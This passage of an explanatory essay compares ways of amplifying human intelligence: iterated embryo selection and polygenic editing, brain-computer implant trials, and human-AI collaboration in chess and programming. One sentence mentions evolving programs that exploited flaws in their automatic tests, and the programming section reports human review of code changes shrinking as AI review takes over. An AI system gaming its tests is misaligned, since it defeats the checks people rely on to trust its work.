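Shulman and Bostrom did not expect drastic effects from one round either. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) they concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much larger changes if laboratories could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because nobody would then have to wait for a child to grow up before starting the next generation. The procedure, *iterated embryo selection*, has four steps:

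1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

This would be a full repeated search, with heredity and many rounds. If each round added the 7 points Nucleus claims for one, five rounds would add 35 points in about two and a half years. The true gain would be smaller, since selection reduces genetic variation. Inbreeding is another problem. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory would need either many donors at the start or much more selection against harmful genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them.

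*New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher. Step 2 is the main technical obstacle, as EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* also says. Researchers have bred live mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but nobody has shown that the method can produce a healthy human baby.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing could add gene variants that neither parent carries, while selection can only choose among combinations of those the parents already have. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that editing ten variants in an embryo would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that editing five would lower "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The effect on cholesterol is so large because a few variants protect strongly against high levels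 and almost nobody has them.

Visscher and colleagues thought it conceivable that editing could one day change intelligence on a large scale, though they did not model this trait. Intelligence looks harder to change than cholesterol. They note that a typical variant linked to a complex trait shifts it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take at least 100 changes, all to the right variants. They report that selection alone would require tens of thousands of embryos per couple to achieve the same gain.

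Finding the right variants to edit is a serious obstacle, because a genetic study usually shows only that a marker tends to occur near whatever causes the effect. A clinic that selects an embryo for the marker usually gets the cause too, since the two sit close together on the same piece of DNA, but editing the marker leaves the cause unchanged. If half the edits change only markers, half of the expected gain is lost, and those edits might do harm elsewhere.

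Editing tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and the danger grows with the number of edits. Visscher and colleagues say that editing on the scale they modelled is not feasible today. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, but say it is highly uncertain whether this will ever be practical or desirable.

Work on single edits continues. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the one-cell stage. An edit made that early can reach every cell of the body, while a later one may miss some.

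| Step | In animals | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing embryos by polygenic score | Works, for example in cattle | On sale, but no adult results |
| Making working eggs or sperm from stem cells | Live mice | No healthy birth |
| Several rounds of selection in the laboratory | Not shown | Not shown |
| Changing one gene in an embryo | Works in many species | He Jiankui announced two births in 2018; otherwise research only |
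| Precisely changing hundreds of variants in an embryo | Not shown | Not shown |

### What the law allows

American law lets parents choose an embryo by its predicted IQ. Carmi Lab described embryo screening as legal in the United States in 2019, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* shows Nucleus still offering predictions of intelligence in December 2026. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. Radar Digital reports that the division found Nucleus had not shown it could accurately pick the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinics to offer and that selecting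 for intelligence lay outside reproductive medicine.

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets clinics test embryos for serious medical conditions but not for intelligence. It also forbids them to transfer a genetically edited embryo to a womb. In the United States, Congress has blocked edited babies indirectly since 2015, by using budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to make them.

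### Beyond the range of the data

A gain of 7 points stays well within the range of people researchers have studied, but iterated selection would go beyond it. At an R² of 0.19, the polygenic score has a standard deviation of about 6.5 IQ points across the population, so a gain of 35 points means a score more than five standard deviations above average. About one person in 20 million has a score that high, and the UK Biobank contains only half a million people. Anyone predicting such a child's IQ would therefore have to assume that genetic effects that add up among ordinary people still add up at much higher scores.

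Some evidence supports this assumption. Visscher and colleagues note that both human data and breeding experiments suggest most genetic effects simply add together. Breeders have also pushed traits far outside their original range, as the difference between broiler chickens and wild jungle fowl shows. But breeders weigh the chickens in every generation, so they notice if something goes wrong. A laboratory that ran five rounds on embryos would see only the score until the children grew up. The effects of any flaw in the score would accumulate over all five rounds, as happened when evolving programs exploited flaws in their automatic tests.

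Linked traits are a likely source of such flaws. Carmi Lab reports that genes that raise IQ also tend to raise the risk of autism and anorexia, but Herasight found that siblings with higher scores reported slightly better health and less neuroticism. Both findings could be true, and neither is much evidence about a child whose score is more than five standard deviations above average. Natural selection had little chance to test combinations of many variants with small effects, which is why combining them gets around part of Algernon's Law and also why nobody knows whether the combinations are safe. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive.

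IQ also stops being a useful measure at very high scores. It ranks people against each other, and a score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 80 billion, roughly ten times the number of people alive. No test could show whether a child had reached that score. Genetics also provides no way to predict which score, if any, would amount to superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### Twenty years per generation

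The delay would be a problem even if all the biology worked. An embryo chosen in December 2026 will turn twenty in 2047, and a research career usually starts later than that. Iterated selection would add a couple of years of laboratory work, and it cannot begin until someone can make working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. If Visscher and colleagues are right about editing, the first people with hundreds of edits would reach adulthood in the 2070s.

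Language models change much faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than a year and a half earlier. A child conceived on the day the older model came out would have been about eight months old when the newer one was released. If a new generation of models appears every six months, forty will appear in the twenty years it takes a child to grow up.

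People with higher IQs might become better geneticists and improve the method. That would be a kind of recursive self-improvement, but each cycle would take at least twenty years.

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. Doctors in Britain and the United States can already treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells. But brain tissue is hard to reach, and Visscher and colleagues don't know whether such treatments will ever work for traits that depend on thousands of variants. Many of the variants that affect intelligence may also act while the brain is developing, in which case editing them in an adult would be too late.

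Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is seven years before children born from embryos selected today would turn twenty. Genetic amplification could therefore come first only if AI progress stalled or governments held it back for decades.

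## Trials of brain implants and of people working with AI

Adults can use brain implants and AI tools, so neither requires the twenty-year wait for a selected embryo to grow up. People with paralysis already operate computers through brain implants, and some programmers leave most of their coding to language models.

### From electrodes to words

In a brain-computer interface, electrodes pick up the electrical activity of neurons, a decoder translates it into intended movements or words, and an output such as a cursor or a synthetic voice carries them out.

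Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man who used such a system at home for 19 months. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and it has left him paralysed and barely able to speak. As part of the BrainGate2 trial, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say something, the system works like this:

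1. The electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely he is to be attempting each English speech sound.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles his own before the illness can read them out.

To move the cursor, he imagines moving his hand, and a separate decoder turns that activity into movements and clicks.

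He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His average speed was 56 words a minute. By his own strict rating, 53% of sentences were exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. In tests where he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, the decoder got over 99% of words right. When he only mouthed the words, which tired him less, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy.

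Other groups have shorter or less detailed results. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. One of its two users typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that electrodes resting on the surface of the brain let one person with ALS use six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. Another person used an implant at home for about seven years.

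Elon Musk's company Neuralink has the most participants of these groups. It had 21 in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and one exceeded 10 bits a second with a cursor in his first week. Ten bits a second is like picking the right square out of 1,024 every second. Neuralink says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits a second. The man in the BrainGate2 trial reached 2.9, although his electrodes were not in the area that controls the hand. Neuralink's figures come from the company and describe its better users, so they are weak evidence of how the average user performs.

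In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then, and that people with ALS may be eligible for the new trial.

All these results concern restoring a lost ability. An implant that lets a paralysed person use a cursor as fast as anyone else is a great achievement, but a healthy person gets the same speed from a mouse. None of these trials enrolled healthy people or tested whether an implant improves reasoning. The evidence on enhancement is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns how quickly people can think and act without an implant.

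### Ten bits a second

Musk wants implants to do more than restore movement. He has said Neuralink's purpose is to create a link to the brain fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI, because communicating through fingers is "just too slow".

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that finger speed does not limit how fast people convey information by typing. They start with a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. A random letter would carry between four and five bits, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second. Typing slows sharply when the text is a random string of letters, which suggests that the brain was relying on the predictability of English.

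Zheng and Meister examined whether muscles set the limit by looking at feats in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Specifying how a cube is scrambled takes about 65 bits, and one champion needed 5.5 seconds to take that in, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to 17.7 bits a second, and the record for memorising a long string of binary digits to 4.9. The senses deliver about a billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

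Ten is only a rough figure, as Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50. They put reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39 by one method, though their letter-counting method gives only 13 for a spoken presentation. The faster rates don't strengthen the case for implants much, because healthy people can already read and speak without surgery.

The letter-counting method can also be used to compare implants with ordinary communication. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the figures below for phones, conversation and the 78-word record. The average typing speed comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers that The New York Times (2024) describes.

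| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, attempted speech with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The man in the BrainGate2 trial already communicates slightly faster than the average typist. If an implant let a healthy writer produce text at the speed of conversation, someone who writes 2,000 words a day would save about 27 minutes of typing but would still have to think of the words. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

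### Replies to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that help people stay upright or recover when they trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. But he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, the kind that matter for science or invention. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could overcome the limit.

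In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits a second, but argues that reading out those decisions still takes detailed recordings. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. This is a good reason to put more electrodes in a patient's brain, but it doesn't imply that the patient will think faster.

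Paradromics has also measured its device carrying more than 200 bits of information a second, as it reports in *Think Fast*. That capacity would help a person communicate faster only if the person could produce meaningful choices at that rate.

A more serious objection is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they could have missed a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers this an open question but expects strongly diminishing returns. This is partly because a decoder may pick up words that the user has considered and rejected, so the user has to confirm which ones to send, and that takes attention. Jiang also doubts that an implant could write a skill straight into the brain, because a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits.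 Stimulation might still help people learn faster.

The 10-bit limit applies to the link between a person and a machine, not to what the machine does with a request. A person can type a 120-word request in a couple of minutes, and a coding agent can then work on it for hours. If the aim is to get more done, a faster link matters less than a more capable agent and a good way to check its work.

### When a partner helps

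*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to fall short of the better partner when they made decisions, and did better when they created something, such as text. They also tended to outperform both partners working alone when the person was the stronger one.

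A person working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 80% right, ten percentage points less than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the person must settle more than 79% of the disagreements correctly. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the person must settle almost 98% of them correctly.

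In this example the person still gains by working with the AI, improving from 70% to 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with the better of the two partners working alone, which is the right test of whether the human adds anything. A pair can fail this test even when the AI improves the person's performance.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used much weaker AI than people have now. Later work has found better ways to combine people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. Groups with several of each did best. However, people have fewer errors to correct as models become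 more accurate.

### Twenty years of chess

Chess shows how quickly the human partner's contribution can shrink. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He then promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but a month later they drew 3–3 when both used computers. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

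At that stage people could still add a lot to a chess computer's play. In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination, and two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later credited the amateurs' win to their skill in directing the machines. He also noted that Hydra, a specialised supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

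By 2017 a chess engine playing without human help could finish first in a major freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may consult engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A skilled human partner seems to have remained useful for about a decade after computers overtook the best human players, and to have added little after that. Freestyle events were too rare for us to date the change precisely.

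Chess engines had an exact measure of success and could play millions of games against themselves. In work where success is harder to measure, human judgment may stay useful for longer than it did in chess.

### Programmers

Programming is the best-studied kind of work where people now use AI heavily. Early gains were small. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the productivity gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. Beginners used AI for more of their code but hardly benefited, which suggests that programmers' own knowledge still mattered. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach describes METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well but still believed it had made them faster.

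Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of code changes developers recorded by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. The gains in finished software were smaller. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

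The researchers think the steps that people still do limit the gain. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two are equally important at first and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula gives a 24% rise in output from 2.8 times as much AI effort, close to the observed 30%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the ceiling would disappear if AI could also do the human steps.

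*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered a doubling of output. Code changes per person did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

The company coped mainly by letting more changes through without human review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes at the start, there were later 310. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number they didn't review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The steady rate of reversals is reassuring, though it would not include faults that nobody had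 noticed yet.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Occasional contributors got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code collections from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower. That gap vanished when each contributor was given equal weight, so a few very active people probably caused it. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the most automated contributors. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI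 cannot fully explain why it is low.

### Amplifying people or replacing them

An AI tool amplifies programmers who direct and check its work, but largely replaces those who approve its changes without reading them. An experimenter could distinguish amplification from replacement by comparing a person working with the AI to the AI working alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues did. The programmer studies instead compare people who use AI with people who don't, or the same people before and after they start using it. These studies can show that people get more done with AI, but not how much the AI would achieve without them.

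The review figures suggest a gradual handover from people to AI. People read faster than they type but more slowly than agents write, so a person who checks everything soon becomes the bottleneck. Companies can remove the bottleneck by checking less or by letting AI do the checking. Both reduce the human contribution, and the second works only if the AI reviewer is reliable.

The gains would compound only if each improvement in what people can do helped them produce the next one sooner. Demirer and colleagues' figures show no such acceleration. The first generation of tools multiplied coding activity by 1.4, the second by another 1.7 and the third by another 1.2. Each new gain also came from a new tool, and the study does not measure whether earlier gains helped to create that tool. Programmers at AI companies use today's models to build the next ones, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests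 that this speeds up progress. But the improvements accumulate in the models, and the people who use them still read, choose and type at about the same speed.

Implant research has a similar pattern. Card and colleagues raised accuracy by giving the same man a better decoder while keeping the same electrodes. He also helped by finding that mouthing words was faster than trying to voice them. But a person can make that kind of discovery only a few times, while engineers can keep improving the decoder. No trial has tested whether using an implant makes anyone better at designing the next one.
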